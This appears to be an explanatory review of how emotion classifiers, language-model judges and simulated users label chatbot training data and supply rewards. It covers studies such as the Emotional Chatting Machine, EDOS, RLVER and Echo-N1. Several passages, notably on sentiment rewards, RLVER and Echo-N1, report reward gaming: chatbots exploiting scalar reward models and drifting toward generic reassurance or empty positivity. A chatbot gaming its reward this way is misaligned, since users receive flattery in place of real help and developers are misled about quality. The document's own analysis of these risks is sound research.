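# Automatic emotion labels in chatbot training and the risks of optimising for them

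## What an emotion classifier measures and how its labels enter chatbot training

An emotion classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a piece of text and outputs either a probability for each emotion on a fixed list or a score on a scale such as positive to negative. Businesses run classifiers on product reviews and social media posts to find out what people like. Chatbot developers use them to label training data. Teaching a chatbot to respond well to feelings takes a lot of dialogue labelled with emotions, and human labellers are slow and must be paid. A pretrained classifier, which someone else has already trained and a developer can run as it is, can label millions of messages for very little money. Its output serves as a weak label, which is a training label that a program produces cheaply in place of a more expensive human one and that is known to be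 wrong sometimes.

Whether that is a good bargain depends partly on what the classifier's number measures, and partly on what training does with the number.

### From a message to a number

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "They gave the job to someone else. Again. Great." A classifier with seven categories might output sadness 0.41, anger 0.24, joy 0.17, neutral 0.09, disgust 0.05, surprise 0.03 and fear 0.01. (All scores in this example are invented.) The word "great" can raise the joy score even when it is sarcastic. The developer can label the message "sadness", the top category, and lose the fact that anger came second, or keep all seven scores and have a more awkward training signal.

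The choice of list matters as well, because a classifier can only output emotions that are on its list. Many datasets use the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions, of which only joy is clearly positive. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) uses 27 emotions, including gratitude, relief, remorse and amusement, plus neutral. A thank-you note that counts as gratitude on this list would probably count as joy on Ekman's.

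The main alternative to a list is a pair of scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to excited. On scales from −1 to +1, the message about the job might score −0.6 for valence and +0.1 for arousal. Kim (2026), in *VA-DPO*, favours the scales, arguing that a single label cannot separate mild, calm melancholy from the deep, agitated kind. But anger and fear are both unpleasant and excited, so they score close together on the scales, even though a good reply to an angry person may be a bad reply to a frightened one. A sentiment classifier is cruder still because it measures only valence, often with just three possible outputs: negative, neutral and positive.

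### Where the classifier gets its own labels

An emotion classifier is trained on text that people or software have already labelled. A developer who downloads one still relies on human labelling, done by other people, for other purposes, on other text.

GoEmotions is a typical source. Demszky and colleagues had 82 raters label 58,000 comments from the forum site Reddit. At least three raters saw each comment and ticked whichever emotions they thought its writer expressed. The raters were all native English speakers from India, and they judged each comment without its author's name or the name of the forum it came from. The comments were at most about 30 words long. *Emo Pillars* (2025), a later project on emotion classification, cites an analysis of the same data which found that more labels fit a comment when its context is missing. For example, a rater who saw only "They gave the job to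 someone else. Again. Great." could defend labelling it as sadness, anger, disappointment or wry amusement.

The other common source of labels is a signal that writers put in the text themselves, such as an emoji. Felbo, Mislove and colleagues (2017), in *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations*, collected about 1.2 billion tweets that contained at least one of 64 common emojis. They hid the emojis and trained a network, DeepMoji, to predict them from the words. DeepMoji outputs 64 probabilities, one per emoji, so nobody has to decide beforehand which emotion each emoji stands for. A developer can then adapt the network to a list of emotions with a small set of human labels. But as Felbo and colleagues point out, people do not always use an emoji to name the feeling in their words. They may add a cheerful one to soften a gloomy sentence.

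In *On the Use of Emojis to Train Emotion Classifiers*, Hussien, Al-Ayyoub and colleagues (2019) labelled Arabic tweets more crudely, using the emojis in them. They assigned each frequent emoji to anger, disgust, joy or sadness, and gave it a strength from a published list of word scores. If a tweet contained emojis of different emotions, they chose the emotion with the larger total. In one of their examples, a tweet had one emoji scored −4 and two hearts scored 3 each, so it went into the training set as joy. This method labelled 22,752 tweets, while people labelled 2,025 by hand. They acknowledged that the automatic labels would be worse, but hoped that having more of them would make up for it.

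### Four things "the emotion of a message" can mean

The phrase can refer to what the writer felt, what the writer meant to show, what a reader perceives, or what a classifier outputs. For example, the person who lost the job might feel humiliated and mean to sound wry, while a reader finds the message bitter and a classifier gives it a sadness score of 0.41.

Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, uses an imaginary tweet by someone named Sara to distinguish what Sara feels, what she is trying to convey and what a reader named Li thinks she feels. These often match, but they can differ. In Mohammad's view, researchers commonly describe their task as finding out what the speaker feels, and this is perhaps the most misused description. Mohammad says that a machine can never infer a person's true emotional state, but that it can pick up some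 small and useful part of it in some contexts.

*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) draws on 7,200 social media posts with pictures, supplied by the 1,101 people who wrote them. The writers labelled both the emotion they had felt during the event behind each post and the emotion the post expressed. The main emotion differed in about 10% of posts, ranging from 2% of those that expressed joy to 15% of those that expressed disgust. The feelings writers left out tended to be negative. Three strangers then read each of 1,440 posts and tried to reconstruct the writer's answers. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, agreement was 0.57 among readers and 0.47 between readers and the writer.

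That second gap matters because dataset builders usually offer agreement among raters as evidence that the labels are good, but raters can agree with each other and share a misreading. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, using 729 posts whose writers had marked the emotions they believed they had expressed. Labels from outside readers, whether human or language model, showed only low to fair agreement with the writers' own. Both studies used social media posts, and a chatbot usually has several earlier turns to go on, so the gap may well be smaller in a long conversation.

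Some data on felt emotion exists. A 2026 research competition used essays that American service workers wrote over several years, each with the writer's own ratings of valence and arousal. One entry, *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026), contrasts these self-ratings with the outside ratings and sentiment scores that most research relies on, which capture a writer's feelings only indirectly.

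What a classifier's output means depends on its training data. A classifier trained on GoEmotions estimates which emotion labels a GoEmotions rater would choose after seeing only the text. DeepMoji estimates which emoji a Twitter user would have added to the text, which is arguably closer to what the writer meant to express, since the writer chose the emoji. Neither was built to estimate how a chatbot user feels. Their outputs are informative about that only to the extent that what the user feels matches what they express and what a reader perceives, as it often does.

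### Three routes into training

The chatbot might answer the message about the job with "Ugh, that's infuriating. You put weeks into that application," and the user might write back, "haha yeah thanks, I feel a bit better." A developer can use a classifier on this exchange in three ways.

One way is to attach a label to the chatbot's reply and train on the labelled pair. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2017) established this method in *Emotional Chatting Machine*. They trained a classifier on sentences that people had labelled by hand, ran it over a large collection of posts and replies, and trained their chatbot on triples of post, reply and the reply's emotion. The emotion serves as a conditioning label, from which the chatbot learns to produce replies of that emotion on request. Given a complaint about arriving late because of traffic, the trained chatbot could answer "Keep smiling! Things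 will get better" when asked for a happy reply, and "It's depressing" when asked for a sad one. In the job example, the classifier would probably mark the reply as angry, and the chatbot would learn it as an example of an angry answer. If the classifier marked it as sad, the chatbot would learn a slightly wrong idea of what a sad answer looks like. This method doesn't push the chatbot towards any particular emotion. Someone still has to decide which one to ask for, a problem Zhou and colleagues left for later.

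Another way is to have the classifier score the chatbot's own text. This score, called bot sentiment, is used as a reward, a number that training pushes the chatbot to raise by making high-scoring replies more probable. The reward can be given to a single reply or to a conversation. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a reward of this type to test their method before turning to human judgements. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and rewarded a language model for continuing book passages with text the classifier scored as positive.

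Under such a reward, the sympathetic "Ugh, that's infuriating" might score 0.1 and "Everything happens for a reason, something great is coming!" might score 0.95, so training would favour the second. The classifier has scored both sentences correctly, and the fault lies mainly in choosing positivity as the target. *DELTA* (2026), a system for psychological counselling, instead gives a higher reward when the emotion probabilities of the counsellor's reply are closer to those of the client. That would favour the sympathetic answer, though it might also reward a despairing reply to a despairing client. Kim's method also borrows the idea of conditioning on labels. It puts a target valence and arousal before the prompt as two numbers, samples several replies, and trains the model to prefer those that a fixed scoring model places nearer the target.

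The remaining method measures user sentiment by scoring the user's next message rather than the chatbot's text. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) ran DeepMoji over users' messages, weighted each of the 64 emojis from negative to positive, and added up the weighted probabilities into a single reward. They combined this reward with other signals, including the length of the conversation and the number of times "ha" occurred in the user's answer, which would be two for the "haha" in the example.

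User sentiment is attractive as a reward because the chatbot doesn't write the user's next message, whereas it can make its own text as positive as it needs to be to earn a reward. However, the user's message does not exist yet when the chatbot chooses its reply, and developers have handled this in different ways. Jaques and colleagues trained on stored conversations, which already included the user's response. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, also started from stored conversations. In one version, they counted a chatbot turn as good if the user's next message was labelled as joy and had at least five words, such as "Haha yeah thanks, I feel a bit better" but not "ok thanks". They then trained a second model to predict whether a turn would count as good from the conversation up to and including that turn, so that it could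 score replies no user had answered yet.

Newer work applies the same idea with different scorers. *WildReward* (2026) grades real users' follow-up messages on a scale where "Okay, next question" counts as neutral and a high grade requires clear positive feeling. Other developers replace the real user with a simulated user, a language model that plays a person in conversation and reports how that person feels. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), the simulated user responds to several alternative replies, and each reply earns +1, 0 or −1 depending on whether the resulting emotion is positive, neutral or negative. In *EIBench* (2026), the simulated user updates two quantities after every reply, one for how upset the person is and one for the state of the relationship with the chatbot.

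### Proxies and what keeps them in check

All these scores are proxies, which are measurable quantities that a developer optimises in place of what they want to improve. Here, a classifier's score stands in for people's judgement of the conversation. Raising a proxy usually improves what it stands for at first. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the proxy after what it stands for has stopped improving or started to get worse.

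Best-of-n sampling is a mild way to optimise for a score. The chatbot generates n replies to the same message and sends the one that scores highest. Pang and colleagues used n = 20. The chatbot itself does not change, so it might have written any of these replies anyway.

Training on a reward changes the chatbot, and developers usually limit the change with a KL penalty (named after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the underlying measure). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the penalty lowers the reward as those probabilities move away from those of the model that training started with. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty, including that it keeps the model's text within the range where the reward is still meaningful, and that it keeps the text coherent and on topic, which a reward for positive sentiment does not ensure.

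A chatbot's score can rise without the chatbot improving. To check for this, a developer needs a held-out evaluator, which is a classifier, a judge or a group of people whose scores were not used in training. Kim, for example, rescored the same outputs with a second model that had not been used in the training. This check is useful but limited because both scoring models learned from the same human ratings and could have picked up the same mistakes from them.

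### Where practitioners divide

Researchers agree that emotion classifiers make errors, but they disagree about whether to replace them with a language model acting as judge, a simulated user, or human annotators, who cost more. They also disagree about whether wrong labels average out in a large enough dataset, as Hussien and colleagues assumed, and whether a chatbot will learn to produce the responses that the classifier wrongly scores highly. Even a perfect classifier would not settle whether a conversation that reads as more positive is better for the user. Pang and colleagues found that selecting for joyful responses cut the share of controversial replies from 17% to 8.5%, but warned that it could also discourage talk about injustice or an ordinary bad day. Practitioners also disagree about which tests should count, because a chatbot trained on a classifier's score will tend to do well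 on that score however else it has changed.

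## The case for classifier labels in place of human annotation

Developers who use classifier labels argue that people cannot label enough messages. They rarely claim that a classifier reads a message better than a person does. The emotional dialogue datasets available before Welivita, Xie and Pu (2021) had far fewer conversations than a chatbot needs to learn to talk from examples. Their paper, *A Large-Scale Dataset for Empathetic Response Generation*, lists IEMOCAP with 151 conversations, MELD with 1,433 and DailyDialog with 12,218, each with only six or seven broad labels.

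They also reported what they paid for human labels. A crowd worker earned 40 cents, plus a possible 10-cent bonus, for labelling a batch of 15 dialogues, which took about four minutes. Three workers labelled each dialogue, so the 10,250 dialogues sent out would have cost about $820 before bonuses and fees. Labelling each of the 2.8 million turns in the finished dataset the same way would have cost about $226,000 and taken nearly 39,000 hours. Labelling another million turns with a classifier takes only some computing time.

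Classifiers can also provide rewards for training. Users seldom press a thumbs-up button, but a classifier can give every message they write a numerical score.

### The Emotional Chatting Machine

To train a chatbot that replies in a requested emotion, Zhou and colleagues needed a very large set of replies, each labelled with an emotion, and no such set existed. They had 23,105 sentences from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, which people had labelled by hand for a research competition, and several million unlabelled replies to posts.

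The researchers dropped the two rarest of the competition's eight categories, fear and surprise, which left about 21,700 sentences in six categories: angry, disgust, happy, like, sad and other. They trained several classifiers on 80% of these sentences, and kept 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Looking words up in an emotion dictionary classified 43.2% of the test sentences correctly. The best of three neural networks classified 62.3% correctly, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

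They then ran that network over the unlabelled replies and kept whatever label it gave. This produced about 4.36 million labelled replies, roughly 250 for every sentence the network was trained on. The most common labels were other (1.37 million) and like (1.23 million), and the rarest was angry (about 235,000). If the network was as accurate on these replies as on the test sentences, about 1.6 million of the labels were wrong.

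During training, each reply's label entered the chatbot's network as a list of 100 numbers, which the network used at every word. Zhou and colleagues added two more components. One is a store of emotion that runs down as the reply goes on and should be empty by the last word. The other is a switch that sets, for each word, the weight given to emotional words such as "lovely" relative to ordinary ones such as "person". They argued that a label alone produces vague replies. This may be because 73.7% of the emotional replies in their data contained only common words whose emotion is hard to make out.

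Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels were noisy but judged the dataset "good enough to train the models in practice". They left to future work the question of how the classifier's errors affect the chatbot's replies.

Human judges gave the classifier labels some support. Three annotators compared replies to 200 posts from the full system, a plain chatbot with no emotion labels, and a simpler version with the labels but without the full system's two extra components. They preferred the full system to the plain chatbot by 61.4% to 38.6%. The simpler version is a better test of the labels' value, and the annotators preferred it to the plain chatbot by 60.2% to 38.8%. It therefore had most of the full system's advantage, even though some of its labels were wrong. The annotators also gave the full system slightly higher marks for content (1.30 against 1.26 out of 2) and found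 that its replies matched the requested emotion more often.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the plain chatbot, though. It cannot be told which emotion to express, so it supplied its six most probable replies to each post, while the other systems supplied their best reply for each of the six emotion categories. An annotator could easily have been comparing the plain chatbot's fifth most probable reply with another system's best reply for a category. Zhou and colleagues attributed the preference partly to the variety of the emotional replies.

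The full system scored lower for content than the plain chatbot when asked for an angry reply (0.98 against 1.22), which Zhou and colleagues blamed on having too few angry examples. It also did poorly on unusual combinations, such as an angry reply to a happy post, which they blamed on a lack of data, the classifier's errors, or both. Training the same chatbot on cleaner labels would have separated these explanations, but they didn't do this. Their experiment is good evidence that labels of this quality are better than none, but it doesn't show how much better the chatbot would have been with accurate ones.

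### EDOS, where people label thousands of dialogues and a classifier labels a million

Nobody checked the classifier on the text it was labelling. It scored 62.3% on competition sentences, and replies in a conversation may be harder to label. Welivita and colleagues partly addressed this problem in EDOS (Emotional Dialogues in OpenSubtitles), a set of one million dialogues from film and television subtitles.

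Subtitles do not mark who is speaking or where a conversation ends. Welivita and colleagues trained a program to guess whether two neighbouring sentences belonged to the same speaker's turn, and it was right about 77% of the time. They started a new dialogue wherever there was a gap of more than five seconds. After cleaning, they had about four million dialogues.

They trained their first classifier on a different dataset, EmpatheticDialogues, in which one person describes an emotional situation and another responds. It had 41 possible labels: 32 emotions, eight things that listeners do (such as questioning, consoling and suggesting) and neutral. Its accuracy was 65.9%, but it classified one sentence at a time and its training data included no subtitles. They used it to choose the million dialogues with the most confident labels, which became the main part of EDOS. They also used it to find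 turns for people to label, taking the 250 most readable for each of the 41 labels from those where its confidence was at least 0.9.

Three crowd workers read each of these turns with the conversation before it and chose one of the classifier's three most probable labels or wrote in another. Each batch included five quiz questions with known answers. At least two workers agreed on 8,913 of the 10,250 dialogues, and Welivita and colleagues discarded the rest. Agreement was moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

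They set some of the human-labelled dialogues aside for testing and expanded the rest automatically. If an unlabelled dialogue was close enough in meaning to a labelled one, it received the same label. They then trained a classifier on the enlarged set, used it to label more dialogues where it was confident, and searched for similar dialogues again. This produced about 14,000 labelled dialogues, which they used to train a final classifier that takes earlier turns into account. This classifier labelled the million dialogues. On the human-labelled test set, it was 65.0% accurate at choosing among all 41 labels, which is much harder than choosing among six.

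The mixed design has advantages over using the first classifier alone. The final classifier had the context, and it learned from people's judgements of the same kind of text that it went on to label. Its error rate on that kind of text is also known, so anyone who uses EDOS has some idea of how many bad labels to expect. People could also notice gaps in the list of labels. *Fine-grained Emotion and Intent Learning in Movie Dialogues* (Welivita, Xie and Pu, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reports that workers suggested new categories such as greeting, commanding and accusing.

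But the human part is smaller than it looks. According to the earlier version, the training data included 5,390 human-labelled dialogues and 9,414 added by automatic expansion, so machine-made labels outnumbered human ones even in data meant to improve on machine labelling. The workers also saw the first classifier's three guesses before they answered, and they wrote in their own label for only 425 dialogues. The right label may nearly always have been among the three, or tired workers may have settled for one that was close. Welivita and colleagues defended the shortlist by arguing that choosing from 41 labels might have produced even worse results, which seems plausible.

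The 65.0% probably also overstates performance a little, because the test dialogues were readable, the first classifier had been confident about them, and at least two workers had agreed on the answer. An ordinary line from a film may meet none of these conditions.

EDOS also provides little evidence about chatbots for its size. Welivita and colleagues trained a chatbot on the dialogues and found that its wording was more varied than that of one trained on EmpatheticDialogues, even on test conversations from EmpatheticDialogues. However, they tested it only with automatic measures and left using the labels to control its replies for future work. So EDOS is mainly evidence that a small budget is enough to produce a million dialogues with labels of roughly known quality.

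### Why a classifier's reward can beat users' votes

One argument for classifier labels is that user votes are sparse. If a user sends a chatbot 20 messages and votes for one of its replies, a developer who trains on votes learns about only that reply. A classifier that scores the user's messages produces 20 scores with no extra work from the user, though each score is less trustworthy than a vote.

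Jaques and colleagues tested this in 2019. Over several months they had collected 14,232 exchanges between users and more than 40 different chatbots, on a website where users could vote each reply up or down. They trained a series of new chatbots on these exchanges, each with a different reward and all with a KL penalty. Ninety paid raters then talked to the study's chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The table gives the sum of the five ratings, out of a maximum of 35.

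| What the chatbot's reward measured | Total rating |
|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the user's messages | 15.40 ± 1.49 |
| Questions the chatbot asked | 14.71 ± 1.63 |
| Words the user wrote in response | 13.70 ± 1.44 |
| Improvement in the user's sentiment over the conversation | 13.60 ± 1.63 |
| Length of the conversation | 13.57 ± 1.84 |
| Users' up and down votes | 13.00 ± 1.65 |
| User laughter | 12.98 ± 1.60 |
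| Similarity in meaning between the user's message and the reply | 12.43 ± 1.75 |

User sentiment performed best of the rewards. The chatbot trained on it even received better votes than the one trained on votes. It was also good at drawing positive messages from new users, whereas the chatbot rewarded for longer user messages was not the best at eliciting longer messages. Jaques and colleagues attributed the poor result for votes to their scarcity. Voting is a chore, and users did it too rarely to provide a good training signal, even though they were instructed to. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes have even less reason to vote.

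However, the error bars are wide and overlap, running from 13.91 to 16.89 for the sentiment chatbot and from 11.35 to 14.65 for the vote chatbot. The gap between the sentiment chatbot and the one rewarded for asking questions is smaller still, and the question reward needs no emotion classifier, since it only looks for question marks and words like "why". User laughter, another reaction that takes users no extra effort, did no better than votes. Even the best of these chatbots averaged only about 3 out of 7. Jaques and colleagues also found that their reward-trained chatbots drew better reactions from users than the model they were trained from, but not better quality ratings.

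I would not put much weight on the exact ranking, then.

The claim that votes are scarce is better supported, and developers of current language models still rely on it. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, and add that those who do often have extreme opinions. They also cite a finding that in about 30% of conversations, users comment on the chatbot's answers in their messages.

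Wang and colleagues used 88,920 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 had labelled these for satisfaction, using criteria it drew from conversations where users had voted, so a few votes helped produce many more machine labels. About 12% of the conversations were labelled dissatisfied and 5% satisfied, while more than four in five gave no clear signal. They trained on the complaints, which were more common and more detailed. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, from 48.7 to 51.7. A rival method that treated the satisfactory replies as examples to copy lowered the score to 37.9. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that satisfied users provide the best training data.

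Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied users' follow-up messages because asking for feedback directly can be disruptive. Training on the content of those messages helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

A developer can also learn from follow-up messages without a classifier. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and replies, "I said YES or NO only." An emotion classifier might detect slight annoyance. The paper's method instead shows the model the complaint and measures how much more or less probable each word of its original reply becomes. Training then encourages the words that gained probability and discourages those that lost it, so the correction should fall mainly on the unwanted words. The sparsity of votes is therefore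 a reason to use what people write, and a classifier's score is only one way to do that.

Frequent rewards are also attractive when a chatbot carries out a task, such as making a booking, because success is clear only at the end, while a classifier can label the user's emotion after every turn. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, a chatbot trained only on example dialogues with emotion labels completed 54.7% of simulated tasks. A reward for success raised this to 56.9%, and adding a reward for the simulated user's emotion raised it to 58.0%. With 3,000 simulated conversations per system, that last gain could easily be due to chance. With the emotion reward alone, completion fell to 49.0%.

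### Who labels dialogue by machine now

Machine labelling is still common in 2025 and 2026. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to label the data, but most recent projects prompt a general language model to choose from a list of emotions.

Some researchers use model labels to study emotion or to train programs that recognise it. *KODIS* (2025), a collection of dispute dialogues, used GPT-4o to score each speaker's emotions. *MELT* (2025) used the same model to relabel lines from the television series *Friends* that already had labels from three people each. *Contrastive Distillation of Emotion Knowledge from LLMs for Zero-Shot Emotion Recognition* (2025) discarded the human labels on 43,400 GoEmotions comments and trained on GPT-4's descriptions of the emotions instead. Saving money on annotation can't be the whole motive in these last two cases, because the human labels already existed.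 GPT-4 was attractive partly because it could describe an emotion in more detail than a fixed list allows. *Empath* (2026) used a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to label crisis counselling messages with 37 emotions on a single graphics processor.

Others use machine labels to train chatbots, and several also have the language model write the dialogue. For the spoken chatbot *OSUM-EChat* (2025), DeepSeek wrote users' questions and labels for how the speaker sounded, then wrote empathetic replies with emotion labels. *Sympatheia* (2026), a voice assistant, used Qwen3-32B to write about 1,000 question-and-reply pairs for each of 12 emotions. In that arrangement the label comes before the text, so an error means that the model failed to write text that fits the label.

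Rewards based on sentiment seem to be less common in chatbots for emotional support. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of that field, describes two deep-learning studies that used rewards, and only one of them rewarded sentiment.

*EmoStance* (Jin, Ge and Tian, 2026) is probably the most elaborate recent labelling effort. Four language models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) each read 99,556 turns from EmpatheticDialogues, chose one of 136 emojis for every turn, and rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. Jin and colleagues kept all four answers, weighted by confidence. If two models chose a hug with confidences of 4 and 5, and the others chose a tear with 3 and a heart with 4, the label would be 56% hug, 25% heart and 19% tear. The researchers then grouped emojis that behave alike, and trained a system to predict from the conversation which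 mixture the next reply should have. Training on mixtures gave somewhat better predictions than training on the single most probable group.

People who checked the labels accepted more than 99% of them as plausible. But when people chose emojis themselves for 120 turns, the overlap with the models' choices was only 0.45, or 0.67 after grouping, where 1 is a perfect match. People evidently accept many labels they would not have chosen.

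Jin and colleagues used the predicted mixture to steer Mistral 7B, a small language model, and asked 20 people to compare its replies with those of seven other systems. Excluding ties and cases where both replies were bad, people preferred the steered model 62.2% of the time overall. Most of that lead came from comparisons with two older designs for empathetic chatbots. Against the same language model fine-tuned without the emoji-based steering, it won 62 times and lost 37, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for testing against seven systems. Against the language model with no extra training, it won 49 times and lost 41. Zhou and colleagues had used their labels to improve a much weaker chatbot.

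## The case for a language model judge or simulated user

Suppose the person who lost the job tells a chatbot that they just want to vent, and the chatbot answers with five interview tips. The person replies, "Great, thanks." A sentiment classifier that reads only this message will probably score it positive, and training on that score will push the chatbot towards giving more tips. Someone who had read the whole conversation would suspect sarcasm, or at best politeness.

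Supporters of this approach think automatic emotion scores are a sound idea and blame the problems on small classifiers that read one message at a time. A large language model can read the whole conversation, consider what the user asked for, and explain its score. Developers use such a model either as a judge, which scores the chatbot's replies from outside the conversation, or as a simulated user, which takes part in it.

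Some direct evidence shows that missing context does damage. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model (a model whose output serves as the reward) to tell replies written by people from replies written by machines. When they trained it on replies without the preceding conversation, it picked up on surface style, which led to replies that sounded human but didn't fit what the user had said. They added examples with context, and in some of these they replaced the user's last message with one from another conversation, so that the model couldn't rely on style alone. This reward model judged humanness rather than emotion, but an emotion classifier that sees only one message also can't tell whether a reply fits the conversation.

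### How RLVER turns a simulated user's mood into a reward

In *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Tencent went further and took the whole reward from a simulated user.

Before any conversation starts, a language model writes a character with a name, age, job, hobbies and way of speaking. It then writes the character's problem, including what happened, who is in conflict with whom, and what the character has already tried. Each character also has one of eight hidden intentions, such as wanting an attentive listener, sincere praise for specific actions, or a critical analysis of what went wrong. The script also describes which kinds of reply will make the character feel better or worse. Wang and colleagues prepared 500 of these scenarios for training and 100 for testing.

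DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, plays the character. After each of the chatbot's replies, it answers questions about what the chatbot meant, whether the reply fits the character's hidden intention, and what the character thinks and feels about it. It then gives a number between −10 and +10, which changes a running emotion score between 0 and 100. Given a second prompt, DeepSeek-V3 writes the character's next message to match the new score without revealing the hidden intention. If the score reaches 100, the character says goodbye satisfied, and if it falls to 0, the conversation has failed. Otherwise the conversation ends at a turn limit. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole conversation.

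In the job example, using invented scores, the character might start at 50 and want only to be heard. The interview tips lower the score by 8 points, and the character writes a curt "Great, thanks." The chatbot then apologises and asks what it was like to get that news again, which raises the score by 9. If the conversation ends at 74, the reward is 0.74. The positive wording of the reply does not inflate the score, because the scorer rates the tips against what the character wants before writing the reply.

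Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in this way. The best version, which also wrote out its reasoning before each reply, raised the model's average score on the 100 test scenarios from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that ended with a fully satisfied character rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended below 10 points fell from 76% to 9%. The score on a separate set of everyday chats rose from 37.8 to 62.1, while the score on a set of maths problems barely changed, from 77.8 to 76.6.

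OpenAI's o3, a larger model of the time, scored 62.7 on the emotional scenarios, well below the trained model, but 83.0 on everyday chat, well above it. Some of what the small model learned evidently applied mainly to the kind of conversation it had practised.

### Whether the reward is verifiable

In mathematics and programming, a reward is verifiable when a program can check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests. Wang and colleagues call their reward verifiable because every change in the score follows from written reasoning about the character, the conversation and the goal. They describe the scores as deterministic and contrast them with those of learned reward models, which come with no explanation. They also argue that a wide range of characters makes it harder for the chatbot to earn high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to measure.

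They offer some evidence from training. The chatbot's praise and deeper expressions of empathy became much more frequent, while it gave little advice. It did not simply write longer and longer replies, which is a common way to please a language model judge.

This evidence is weaker than the word "verifiable" suggests. An ordinary emotion classifier is deterministic too, but giving the same message the same score every time doesn't make the score right. Written reasoning makes a score easier to inspect, but there is still no known correct answer to check it against. The rise in praise could mean that the chatbot learned to be kind, or that it learned what DeepSeek-V3 rewards.

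The main result doesn't show which explanation is right, because DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. The test characters were new, but the same model interpreted their feelings, using the same instructions and the same eight intentions. The appendices report no tests with a different model as the user and no ratings by people. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the simulator's scores correlated strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy in individual messages. But the chatbots in that work had not been trained on the simulator, and a score may stop tracking quality once a chatbot is optimised for it.

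Wang and colleagues also built a more demanding simulated user, which was more reserved and gave credit only when the chatbot addressed its actual goal. The best chatbot's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 with this version. They acknowledge that the standard simulated user may respond well to general encouragement that misses its goal, so the reward leaves at least some room for generic reassurance. They also noticed that chatbots trained without the reasoning step drifted towards safe phrases such as "I'm here for you", and one of these still scored 61.7.

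Training on the demanding simulated user did not help. The resulting chatbot scored 66.4 on the standard test and only 44.7 on the demanding one, where it did worse than the chatbot trained on the easier user. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model seldom earns points from a demanding user and so has little to learn from. A developer may therefore have to accept a more lenient scorer for training to work.

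### Echo-N1 and the use of a reference answer

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the companion chatbot Echo-N1 at the company NatureSelect, regard empathy as impossible to verify because the same reply can seem intrusive to a reserved user and natural to an expressive one. They also chose not to have annotators rate replies directly, because they thought annotators would gradually start rating replies by what they themselves would like to hear.

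Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer from the conversation what sort of person the user was and what they would welcome or dislike. Gemini then wrote five replies, graded from poor (1 point) to excellent (5 points), with reasons for each grade. The person who had originally annotated the conversation checked the results. Gemini next rewrote replies with 3 points or fewer to produce a "golden" answer. The researchers excluded replies with 4 or 5 points because attempts to improve them often made them worse. They trained the empathy reward model on pairs of golden and weaker replies.

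To train the chatbot itself, they took one of Gemini's 3-point replies to each conversation as a reference. The chatbot earned +1 only if its reply beat the reference. They dropped conversations in which the chatbot already won easily, because it could learn little more from them.

Zhang and colleagues compared this arrangement with a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number for a reply. The chatbot gamed the scalar model severely, while training with a generative judge, reference answers and pass-or-fail rewards remained stable. One plausible reason is that a scalar score keeps rising as a reply shows more of whatever the model rewards. If the model rewards warmth, a gushing reply scores higher than a warm one. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a reply that already beats the reference gains nothing from further exaggeration. But the arrangement changes several things at once, so the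 stability may not come from the language model's better understanding of emotion. A developer could also create a pass-or-fail reward with an ordinary classifier, by scoring a reply and a reference and rewarding the reply only if it scores higher.

Using Gemini to infer the user's preferences doesn't fully solve the problem with annotators either, because Gemini is also an outside reader and can misread a writer as human readers do.

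### Rewarding each turn for the change it brings

A single reward at the end of a conversation also credits the parts that didn't help along with those that did. In the job example, the reward of 0.74 covers both the interview tips and the apology, although only one of them helped.

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later project by some of the Echo-N1 researchers, tackles this by describing the simulated user's state with three numbers, one for each kind of support the user still needs: help in understanding the situation (cognitive empathy), recognition of their feelings (affective empathy), and encouragement to move forward (proactive empathy). If the numbers are x, y and z, the user's distance from feeling fully supported is √(x² + y² + z²). After each reply, a language model judge updates the three numbers, and the reward is the distance before the reply minus the distance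 after it.

Suppose the job applicant's needs are 2, 6 and 3, which gives a distance of 7. A sympathetic reply brings them to 2, 1 and 2, which reduces the distance to 3 and earns a reward of 4. If the next reply changes nothing, it earns 0, even though the applicant is still in a fairly good state. If the reward were based on the state itself, the second reply would get credit for the improvement the first one made.

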